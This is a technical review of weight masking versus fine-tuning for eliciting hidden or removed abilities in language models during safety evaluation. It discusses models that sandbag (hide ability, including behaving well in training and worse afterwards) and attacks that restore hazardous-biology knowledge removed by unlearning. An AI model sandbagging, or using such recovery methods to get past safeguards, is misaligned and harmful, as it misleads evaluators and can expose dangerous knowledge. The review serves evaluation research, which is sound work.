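For p = 0.1, H(p) is 0.469 bits per weight, so a mask that switches off 10% of seven billion weights can carry about 3.3 billion bits, or 410 megabytes. The answer key for a thousand four-option questions takes 2,000 bits, so the mask could hold more than a million of them.

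A mask that switches off 51 of a model's 1,024 attention heads can be chosen in about 2²⁹⁰ ways, so the choice carries about 290 bits, roughly as much as 36 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold the contents of a virology course. If such a mask takes a model from guessing to expert answers on new virology questions, nearly all the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Even 290 bits are enough to produce a false result in two ways. They could encode the answers to 145 four-option questions, so the test questions must be new. They could also encode a simple trick that works on new questions, such as preferring the longest option.

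These figures are upper limits on what a mask could hold, and an actual mask may hold far less. But large masks do store what training puts into them. In *Masked Random Noise for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied a setting where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back their changes. Each device instead sent a mask with one bit per weight. The server applied the mask to random noise and added the result to the model. The final accuracy was similar to the ordinary method's. These masks were applied to noise rather than the model's own weights, but they show that one bit per weight is enough to carry the results of a training session.

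Zhang and colleagues count differently and conclude that masking makes a model simpler. If each weight takes b bits to write down, removing a fraction p of them saves b · p bits per weight, which is more than the H(p) bits per weight needed to record the mask. This is a sensible way to measure the length of the whole masked model. But an evaluator already has the model and wants to know how much the mask might have added to it, so only the H(p) bits are relevant.

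### Elicitation and teaching

Research on fine-tuning has tried to distinguish eliciting an ability a model has from teaching it one it lacks, using the amount of information involved as the main evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

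Even at 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 1,600 bits, so a mask with billions of bits is far larger than elicitation seems to need. An evaluator who wants to show that a mask revealed an ability should therefore look for the smallest mask that works. For instance, specifying which 1,000 of seven billion weights to switch off takes about 24,000 bits. If a mask that small produces most of the gain, it is much harder to argue that the mask contains the ability.

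The size of a mask is only a ceiling, so it would be better to measure how much the search actually learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to do this for fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, record how many bits it would need to encode the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives that answer. Call this ℓᵢ for example i. After training, measure the average number of bits per answer on new questions, L. With n training examples, the excess description length is

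EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 questions with four options each. It guesses on the first 20, which takes 2 bits per answer, then learns the task and needs 0.5 bits per answer from then on, including on new questions. The total is 20 × 2 + 980 × 0.5 = 530 bits. Subtracting the 500 bits that 1,000 answers would take at the final rate gives an EDL of 30 bits. A second model starts and ends at the same levels but improves steadily over all 1,000 questions. It averages 1.25 bits per answer, so its total is 1,250 bits and its EDL is 750 bits. Both models finish with the same score, but the second had to absorb 25 times as much information from the examples, which suggests that training taught it the ability.

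*Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching and that a single example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment that provides evidence about causation. Teaching a model a component skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This result also suggests a continuum between revealing an ability and creating one. A mask might connect a model's knowledge of chemistry with its knowledge of laboratory technique, producing an ability that was neither fully present nor fully absent before.

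All of this work concerns fine-tuning, so applying it to masks is an extrapolation. The definition carries over easily, since it needs only a log of the search and a set of new questions, but the published cut-offs don't. Donoway and colleagues compared small trainable add-ons with full fine-tuning and found that the add-ons fell behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. A mask entry can hold at most one bit, so a mask would stay below the teaching cut-off even if it created the ability.

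EDL also depends on the training method. A mask search that starts from a random mask starts with a damaged model, and repairing that damage would show up as learning. An evaluator should therefore start as close to the intact model as possible. The evaluator should also score only the answers themselves, because learning the required answer format produces a burst of apparent learning at the start of training.

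### Control tests

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for the controls. The researchers took models with a hidden behaviour and control models without it, and trained a small share of each model's adjustable parameters on examples that openly showed the behaviour. One test used five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters succeeded because the models with a hidden behaviour learned it faster.

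The two models differed only when the researchers trained an intermediate share of the parameters. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that the models were already capable of, so their percentages are weak evidence about dangerous knowledge. But the warning about size still applies to masks, because a search over billions of entries may raise the score of even a model that knew nothing.

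Random masks are the easiest control. The evaluator switches off the same number of weights in each layer, chosen at random, and repeats this several times. If the random masks raise the score about as much as the learned one, the search for particular weights contributed nothing, and the gain probably comes from general disruption, for example of the model's refusals. This control is worth running, but even a learned mask that easily beats random ones may have created the whole ability. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, random masks did nothing for untrained networks, while learned masks brought the same networks to 95% accuracy.

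The most informative control is to run the same search on a model that lacks the knowledge, ideally one of the same size and design trained without the relevant material. Suppose both models score 26% on a four-option test without a mask, and the target scores 60% with one. The examples and the search can account for most of the target's gain if the control reaches 55% with its own mask, but not if it stays near 30%. The control should match the target in general ability, since a weaker model might fail to learn from the examples for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge. A network with random weights is therefore a poor control, since it can't read the questions.

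To test the procedure, the evaluator shuffles the answers among the training examples, learns a mask from them, and scores the mask against the correct answers to new questions. Shuffling breaks the link between questions and answers, so the score should be close to chance and EDL should be close to zero. A high score on the shuffled training examples would show that the mask is big enough to memorise them, and that its score on the real training examples therefore can't be used as evidence.

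If the score on new questions rises well above chance despite the shuffling, the likely explanations are that someone used the test answers to choose the mask, or that the model already contained the knowledge and the search only got it to stop refusing or to answer in the right format. A second, unused set of questions can distinguish between the two. A score near chance doesn't show that the original mask created the ability, since a search for a suppressed ability also needs correct answers to guide it.

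Held-out tasks provide stronger evidence than held-out questions, because new questions on the same topic may call on facts that the training examples supplied. If the evaluator trains the mask on bacteria and tests it on viruses, or trains it on ordinary biology and tests it on hazardous biology, the examples can't have supplied most of the answers. A gain that carries over is therefore strong evidence that the mask revealed an existing ability. If the gain is confined to the topics in the examples, the mask may have created the ability or removed an obstacle that affected only those topics. An evaluator would then give more weight to results from the model that lacks the knowledge.

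### Choosing the best of many masks

A mask can pass these tests and still have an inflated score if the evaluator tried many random starts, layers and shares of weights and reported only the best score. The size of the inflation depends on the number of masks tried, the number of questions and how similar the masks are.

Suppose 50 masks all give a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on the same 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy. The best-scoring mask therefore scores about 58%, eight points above its true accuracy. The excess would be about five points with 10 masks and about eleven with 1,000, so it grows slowly with the number of masks tried. Using 800 questions instead of 200 would halve it.

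In practice the errors are correlated, because masks of the same model get many of the same questions right. If all 50 masks gave the same answers to 160 of the questions and differed at random on the other 40, the excess would fall to about 3.6 points. Eight points is therefore too high an estimate for similar masks, but a fair one for very different masks.

Zhang and colleagues' results may contain some error of this kind. They chose which layers to mask by comparing scores across groups of layers, apparently on the same benchmarks they later used for the final results. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so LLaMA3.1-8B's gain of 2.5 points on it is about four problems.

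Choosing the mask on half of the 200 questions and scoring it on the other half raises the standard error from 3.5 to 5 points, so it is better to write new questions for the final score.

The control model needs as many attempts at learning a mask as the target model. Testing the chosen mask on fresh questions corrects for a high score that came from luck, but when masks differ in quality, the best of 50 will still usually beat a single attempt. An evaluator who learned 50 masks for the target and one for the control would therefore usually find a difference between the two models even if both had the same knowledge.

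## Masking against fine-tuning on models with knowledge removed

Unlearned models are good test cases for masking because researchers know what each model could do before the unlearning. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, removing weights might restore it. If a model never had the knowledge, masking can recover little, but fine-tuning can still teach it. The main studies of unlearned models used pruning rules and fine-tuning rather than learned masks, so applying their results to learned masks is partly inference.

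### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. Each method used 1,600 passages about hazardous biology, plus up to 1,600 ordinary passages to protect the model's other knowledge. Some methods scramble the model's activations when hazardous text appears. One trains the model to answer as an ignorant model would, and another trains it to withstand simulated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues saved eight snapshots per method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

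The researchers attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to search for text to add to the prompt, and three worked without gradients, including a human-written prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one pruned 15% of its weights with WandA, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used Wikipedia text, and two used biology papers. Of those two, one changed all the weights and the other changed only a small add-on.

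The test was WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions about biology relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The table shows results for each method's best snapshot, including a conversation score from 0 to 1 that measures how usable the model remained.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
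|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

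Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points on all six removal methods that kept the model usable. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance has little practical value.

Che and colleagues say the fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes some runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the best scores may have taken more than 16 steps. In a smaller experiment without this problem, a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Those passages contained at most about 33,000 tokens and left out the hazardous material, so they can't have taught the model most of the answers, and the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

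On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because 64 of the models are snapshots from only eight kinds of training on one original model. On that original model, which had no knowledge removal to undo, the best tampering attack reached 71%, compared with 75% for the best input attack.

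### Pruning with a general rule

Pruning was much less effective than fine-tuning. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by which models they succeeded on, pruning was in the same group as fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and the input attacks that use no gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers had a different pattern of successes from nearly all the other attacks. It also produced the largest gains, which the grouping does not measure.

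The difference came from what each attack was designed to do, not from how much compute it used. WandA's pruning rule doesn't take biology into account, and it tends to keep weights that strongly suppress an answer. Pruning took 224 forward passes and no backward passes, while fine-tuning took between 1 and 16 of each. One of the gradient-based input attacks took at least 5,120 forward passes.

The result is therefore good evidence against using WandA to find the most an unlearned model can do, but very weak evidence about learned masks, which Che and colleagues didn't try.

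Pruning's one advantage was that its gains rose and fell with those of the input attacks, including the institute's private one. It may therefore help predict which models are vulnerable to prompts, even though it recovers little itself.

The experiments also don't show how far a gain on one test carries over to another. Scores on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on a separate biology test from the institute, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Che and colleagues found that the WMDP-Bio gains from most tampering methods couldn't predict the remaining variation, although those from pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did somewhat better.

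### Pruning aimed at the hazardous subject

A more selective kind of pruning gets much closer to fine-tuning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights that originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. They scored each weight's importance for hazardous biology and for general knowledge, then switched off the weights that mattered only for hazardous biology. This weight mask is chosen with the dangerous subject in mind, but by a scoring rule rather than a search that keeps adjusting the mask.

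Weight masking was tested on models trained with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and on models given ordinary refusal training with DPO. For comparison, the same models were fine-tuned on five examples from the hazardous material.

| Training method | Weights switched off | Before | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 47.4% |
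| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

Pruning produced 61% to 77% of the gain from fine-tuning and lowered general knowledge scores by about two points at most. Switching off less than 1% of the weights added 24 points to the RMU model's score. A comparison with WandA suggests that the choice of weights matters a great deal, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

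A mask can miss knowledge that a model still has. When Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from the same RMU model's activations, without changing its weights, it scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model. Nearly all the knowledge was therefore still there, and the pruned model's score of 54.0% understated it. A developer who relied on that mask to test against a 60% threshold would have wrongly concluded that the model fell below it.

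Łucki and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the only one of their methods that could have taught the model something new. Masks on random networks show that masking in general can't be assumed to teach nothing new, and choosing 0.9% of seven billion weights can encode up to about 500 million bits. But scoring the weights and then removing some provides far less opportunity to encode answers than a search with thousands of corrections. The success of the activation method also makes it likely that most of the gain on the RMU model was recovered knowledge.

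WMDP-Bio itself is a bigger worry. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on it. Three larger language models that saw only the answer options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. A mask that merely stopped a model from avoiding such shortcuts could raise its score from 25% to about 50% without restoring any knowledge of biology. The pruned NPO model's 40.4% is well within that range, and even 54.0% would be inconclusive without the evidence from the activations. Most of Che and colleagues' best tampering scores are above 60%, which is harder to explain by shortcuts.

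### Why removing weights can restore knowledge

Removing weights should work when unlearning has added something that blocks an answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call the blocking parts "spurious unlearning neurons": neurons that come to suppress the target knowledge while the neurons that hold it stay intact. They measure a neuron's influence on an answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h

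where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it works against it.

When both signals in the two-weight network are 1 and the output stands in for P, a has an influence of 1 × 3 = 3. Erasing the knowledge would reduce that influence to 0. Hiding the knowledge would leave a's influence at 3 and give s an influence of −4, which a mask could remove.

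Yang and colleagues compared these influences before and after unlearning facts about celebrities from two models with about three billion weights each. With most unlearning methods, negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank, as one would expect if the knowledge were hidden. With one method, positive influence increased.

They then retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. A Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent, the simplest method, got 68% of the remaining questions right, compared with 92% before unlearning. Other methods gave lower scores, some of which are weak evidence that the model recovered knowledge. Each question had three options, and the test included only questions the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so retraining that only reshuffled its guesses would score about 33%. After retraining on ordinary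 instructions instead, no Llama model scored above that level, but one Qwen model reached 64%.

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues added a penalty during unlearning that discourages negative influence from growing. After the same retraining on a tenth of the facts, the Llama model with the penalty scored 15%, compared with 48% for the method theirs builds on. This supports the view that suppression makes the knowledge easy to recover. But they never switched off the suppressing neurons to see whether the answers returned, which would have tested masking directly. Łucki and colleagues' pruning comes closer to that test, though they chose weights by importance rather than by negative influence.

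The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which words the model connects. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation based on prompting. It attributes unlearning to a shift in the model's focus away from the key words in a question, and finds that pointing the model back to those words recovers about twice as much knowledge as sampling varied answers. Where this explanation holds, a mask and a prompt can counteract the same shift in focus, so a high masked score is a good reason to look for a prompt that recovers the knowledge.

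A mask search may fail to find some hidden knowledge even though a suitable mask exists. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* that simple unlearning leaves harmful circuits dormant, and that training can't locate a dormant circuit because no gradient passes through it. Suppose the toy network's output goes through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. With both signals at 1, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1 and the output is 0. A tiny change in either weight leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the scores in a mask search never change, even though the mask (1, 0) would raise the output to 3.

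Fine-tuning also misses dormant circuits, so this is no reason to prefer it to masking. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and these let a little gradient through. A mask search could also start from several masks. Sondej and colleagues offer dormancy as a hypothesis. Their method first retrains a copy of the model to reactivate the dormant circuits, then uses that copy to work out what to erase. Models with up to a billion weights resisted relearning better after this method than after TAR, which fits the hypothesis, but the researchers tested only fine-tuning and not masks.

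### Models that never learned the subject

Masking should do worst on a model that never saw the relevant material. O'Brien and colleagues created such models by filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and the models differed only in the filtering. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a higher-quality mix with more science.

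The filter first checked documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. For both filtered versions in the table below, it removed every document containing at least two of the terms from the main phase of training, or 8.4% of the total. For the "strong" version, the same rule removed 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. For the "weak" version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%. Even when the small model reviewed flagged documents in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

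| Measure | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without questions open to shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The third row is the most informative because the model never sees the options together and so can't compare them for clues. There, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also further trained two of the models on almost 99,000 questions from other subjects. Scores rose by only about two points for both the filtered and unfiltered models, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap on multiple-choice questions.

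The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology, including those from which the WMDP-Bio questions came. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. That is roughly 9,000 times as much text as Che and colleagues used in the single step that restored over 25 points to most of their unlearned models. The studies used different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is large enough to suggest that filtered models differ in kind from unlearned ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the best unlearning method in the comparison.

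A model that resists fine-tuning on 305 million tokens may still be teachable with more, since that is only about one token for every 1,800 in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect getting good data to be the bigger obstacle. Their hazardous collection contained 24,453 papers, and creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Material about actual weapons would probably be even harder to assemble.

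Nobody seems to have published a mask search on models with knowledge removed. A small mask, or one learned from a few hundred questions, should recover little, because neither the weights nor the examples contain the missing facts. The effect of a large mask learned from hundreds of millions of tokens is harder to predict. It could store a good deal of biology, and masking has matched fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. But training such a mask would teach the model new facts, and an attacker with that much data could fine-tune instead.

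A mask could also raise a filtered model's score without adding any biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise a change to their filtered models' activations. The change worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when the options were hidden, and they suspect that it taught the models a general trick for choosing among options. They also trained filtered models on biology papers that they had deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores often went up. A learned mask could have the same problem, so an evaluator should repeat the test with the options hidden before treating a higher score as evidence of knowledge.

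The filtered models would also make good controls for a mask search. O'Brien and colleagues released them with the unfiltered model, so an evaluator could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then run the same mask search on the unlearned model and a filtered one.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions about hazardous biology. An attacker with the right documents may therefore get more from a filtered model by putting them in the prompt than by masking its weights. A low score after masking shows little about what the model could do with a search tool.

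## Masking against fine-tuning on models that hide an ability

Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, are a cleaner test of masking than unlearned models, which may have lost some of the knowledge. But nobody seems to have tried a learned weight mask on them. The closest experiments switch off attention heads or edit activations.

### Password-locked models and the case for fine-tuning

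Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual design for studying models that hide an ability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The finished model performs like the weaker one without the password, and researchers can measure how much ability it is hiding by testing it with the password.

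On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise. A letter chosen from four options carries at most two bits.

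Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, added a harder design called circuit breaking, which further trains a password-locked model so that its activations move far from their usual values whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, while steering the activations failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

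Some later work supports that advice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those two. Prompting mostly misled the second team. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked answer from the test brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers discovered this for one of them only after the game.

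Good demonstrations may not exist for abilities that exceed the evaluator's own. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, can still elicit them. Neither step was reliable alone. The combination failed when the model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and sandbag afterwards. A mask search would probably have the same weakness, because if the model answers properly during the search, there are no errors to correct.

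Two papers from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning is not always the best way to elicit a hidden ability. The method in one switches off attention heads, and the method in the other changes a single number in the model's activations.

### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues choose which heads to switch off by comparing how the heads work together when the model is honest and when it sandbags:

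1. Run the model on the same 400 questions with an honest prompt and with a prompt that tells it to underperform. Record each head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. In each condition, link the quarter of head pairs whose outputs vary together most closely.
3. Sort the heads into groups that work closely together, using honest runs on a separate set of questions.
4. Find the heads that lose the most links within their own group when the model sandbags, and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

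Links within groups became rarer under sandbagging in all four models tested, with each of the four grouping methods. Switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was trying to answer correctly. The choice of which heads to switch off holds too little information to store the answers, so a large gain from switching them off suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

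The table gives MMLU scores for two models prompted to sandbag. A "prefill" is an opening that the evaluator writes for the model's reply, which commits the model to giving the correct answer. "Few-shot" means the prompt begins with five questions and their correct answers.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model sandbags) | 24.25% | 27.25% |
| Random heads off | 22.40% | 27.05% |
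| Chosen heads off | 53.00% | 64.75% |
| Prefill | 30.75% | 67.75% |
| Prefill, chosen heads off | 36.75% | 68.00% |
| Few-shot | 15.58% | 73.00% |
| Few-shot, chosen heads off | 19.42% | 76.50% |
| Noise injection | 33.00% | 56.45% |
| Full fine-tuning, four demonstrations | 68.05% | 63.55% |
| Chosen heads with learned parameters | 71.35% | 70.25% |

On Mistral, fine-tuning beat ablation (switching heads off) by about 15 points. It beat ablation combined with prefill by 31 points, but that comparison is less fair because ablation alone scored 53.00% and adding the prefill lowered the score. Niyigaba and colleagues do not explain why. Even the 15-point gap may make ablation look more effective than it is, since ablation raised Mistral's score by only 12 to 18 points on the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, compared with 29 in the table.

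The order reverses on Qwen, where ablation with few-shot prompts beat fine-tuning by 13 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prompts, which raised the score from 27.25% to 73.00% by themselves. Switching off the chosen heads added 3.5 points, while switching off random heads added about one. The comparison mostly shows that five examples in a prompt did better than four examples used for fine-tuning.

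Ablation alone raised Qwen's score by 37.5 points, but it seems to remove much the same obstacle as the prompts do, so it adds little once they have worked. On a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts worked badly and ablation mattered more. Few-shot prompting scored 20.00% alone and 47.08% with the chosen heads ablated, while fine-tuning a small add-on reached 74.45%.

The last row of the table isn't masking. This method replaces the output z of each chosen head with

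g · z + u(vᵀz)

where g is a number and u and v are lists of numbers. At the start, g and u are zero, which is the same as switching the head off. Training on four correct demonstrations then adjusts all three. A mask can only keep or remove what is there, while this formula can rescale a head's output and write something new. On Mistral, ablation alone accounts for 29 of the method's 47-point gain, and the learned parameters account for the other 18. The same training applied to random heads took Mistral to about 55%, so the learning contributes a great deal even when the heads are badly chosen. Citing the 71.35% as proof that masking beats fine-tuning would be a mistake.

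### Noise injection

Noise injection adds small random numbers to all of a model's weights. This random damage may break the sandbagging before it breaks the ability, which would raise the model's score. Like a random mask, noise injection doesn't target particular weights.

Masking works on some models prompted to sandbag. It roughly doubled Qwen's MMLU score and raised Mistral's by about nine points, but the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell slightly. Masking does badly on models trained to sandbag. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested it on eleven password-locked models and recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores.

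Adding noise to the weights is therefore a first check that takes little compute. A clear rise in performance suggests that something is suppressing the ability, but the lack of a rise shows very little. Noise results are also poor evidence about learned masks, because a search can find particular weights that random changes would almost never select.

### Four demonstrations

Fine-tuning did much worse in this comparison than in most other studies, and the small number of demonstrations is a likely reason. On Qwen, the five fine-tuning runs averaged 63.55% with a standard deviation of 19.33 points. Four runs at 72% and one at 29% would give nearly the same figures. If the runs were split like that, an evaluator who repeated the fine-tuning and kept the best run would have reported about 72%, and most of masking's 13-point lead would disappear.

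More demonstrations had a similar effect. With sixteen, fine-tuning on Qwen averaged 73.75% and the standard deviation fell to about two points, which cut ablation's lead to less than three points. On Mistral, sixteen demonstrations did no better than four, but fine-tuning was already well ahead of ablation there.

Having few demonstrations may have a larger effect on models with a trained lock. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned a password-locked Mistral chat model on four demonstrations, and it averaged 17.78%. A prefill alone reached 50.27%, and switching off heads as well added nothing. The low fine-tuning score fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice locks need a few hundred demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues succeeded with one demonstration, but it was a full transcript of a stronger model solving the task. They also trained on it for many passes and kept the pass that scored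 highest on the test, which biases the result upwards.

Fine-tuning on four single-letter demonstrations is easy to beat, so an evaluator comparing a masked score with fine-tuning should fine-tune several times, on either hundreds of short answers or a few fully worked ones. The evaluator should then use separate questions to choose which run to keep.

Still, a small budget can be realistic because correct answers to dangerous questions are scarce. The ranking of heads doesn't use any. A learned weight mask would not have this advantage, because its search needs correct answers, as fine-tuning does.

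### Why removing something may not open the lock

Le and colleagues explain why switching off weights can fail even when the ability is intact. They record a model's activations at the end of the prompt, with and without the password, and define a direction v as the difference between the two averages. If h is the model's activation at some layer, hᵀv measures how far h lies along v.

In one model with 1.5 billion weights, this number was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. The researchers then moved it gradually from one value to the other and measured accuracy on questions they had kept aside. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level for about half of the way, rose steeply, and levelled off. The middle of the rise came 61% of the way along, at

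−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

Setting the number to zero removes the suppression, since the number is no longer negative, but moves it only 29% of the way. The model stays locked because it answers properly only when the number is clearly positive.

Zeroing recovered 26% of the gap in this model and 34% in an eight-billion-weight Llama model. It recovered 93% in Qwen3-4B, where the unlocked value was close to zero. Setting the number to its unlocked value, which Le and colleagues call reference-grafting, recovered 90% to 101% of the gap.

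Zeroing is also erratic. Averaged over all the runs on these three models, it recovered 34%, 68% and 77%, with standard deviations of about 30 points. Across all eleven password-locked models, the averages ranged from 6% to 101%, while those for fine-tuning ranged from 90% to 103%. The 6% came from the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, so an evaluator who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that this model lacked an ability it had in full.

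Sandbagging is easier to undo by zeroing directions in a model's activations when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from fine-tuning. In prompted models, the value along these directions is already close to zero when the model answers honestly. Zeroing one to three of them recovered 85% to 102% of the performance lost to sandbagging in two models. This may be why Niyigaba and colleagues had fairly good results on prompted models, though they switched off attention heads rather than directions.

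### What carries over to weight masks

A weight mask could unlock the model where setting hᵀv to zero fails, because a mask deletes the contributions of particular weights and leaves hᵀv equal to the sum of the rest. Suppose the locked value of −28 is the sum of +40 from some weights and −68 from others. A mask that removes the second group leaves +40, which is above the gate at 31, so the model unlocks.

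Now suppose the −28 is the sum of +10 and −38, and the unlocked value is high only because the password triggers an extra signal. The best mask removes the −38 and leaves +10, but the model stays locked. No deletion at this point can supply the missing signal, whereas fine-tuning could teach the model to produce it without the password. Masking should therefore work well against locks that add a harmful signal but poorly against locks that withhold a necessary one. We can't tell which kind of lock a model has from its locked score.

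The success of an edit also depends on which layer it is applied to. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes sandbagging as a two-stage process in which early layers add a signal to underperform to the activations, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. An edit fails if it is made so early that later layers add the signal again, or so late that the answer is already determined. A single edit at a well-chosen layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, on three models with seven or eight billion weights.

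A weight mask covers every layer at once, so it could in principle prevent the intention from being written. But broad edits also do damage. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing all the candidate layers recovered less than editing the single best one. Le and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model, where editing five chosen layers recovered 100% of the gap and editing the whole range of layers recovered 45%. Evaluators should therefore try masks of several sizes, since a larger one may recover less.

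How the heads to remove are chosen can matter even more. On one model trained to sandbag, switching off heads chosen by their links gave 87%, while switching off the same number chosen by how much their outputs changed under sandbagging gave 37%. Both rules were sensible, but only the first would have revealed most of the ability.

### When the error is low and when it is high

A masked score will usually understate a password-locked model's ability if the mask only removes signals and the lock works by withholding one. Fine-tuning with a decent budget will then elicit more of that ability. With only four single-letter demonstrations, though, the fine-tuned score can fall below the masked score and be the underestimate.

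Masking and fine-tuning can both fail on circuit-broken models. Many layers in these models change the activations, so undoing one change leaves the others in place. On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, reference-grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the password still unlocked nearly all of the ability. Low scores from both methods would not have shown that the ability was absent.

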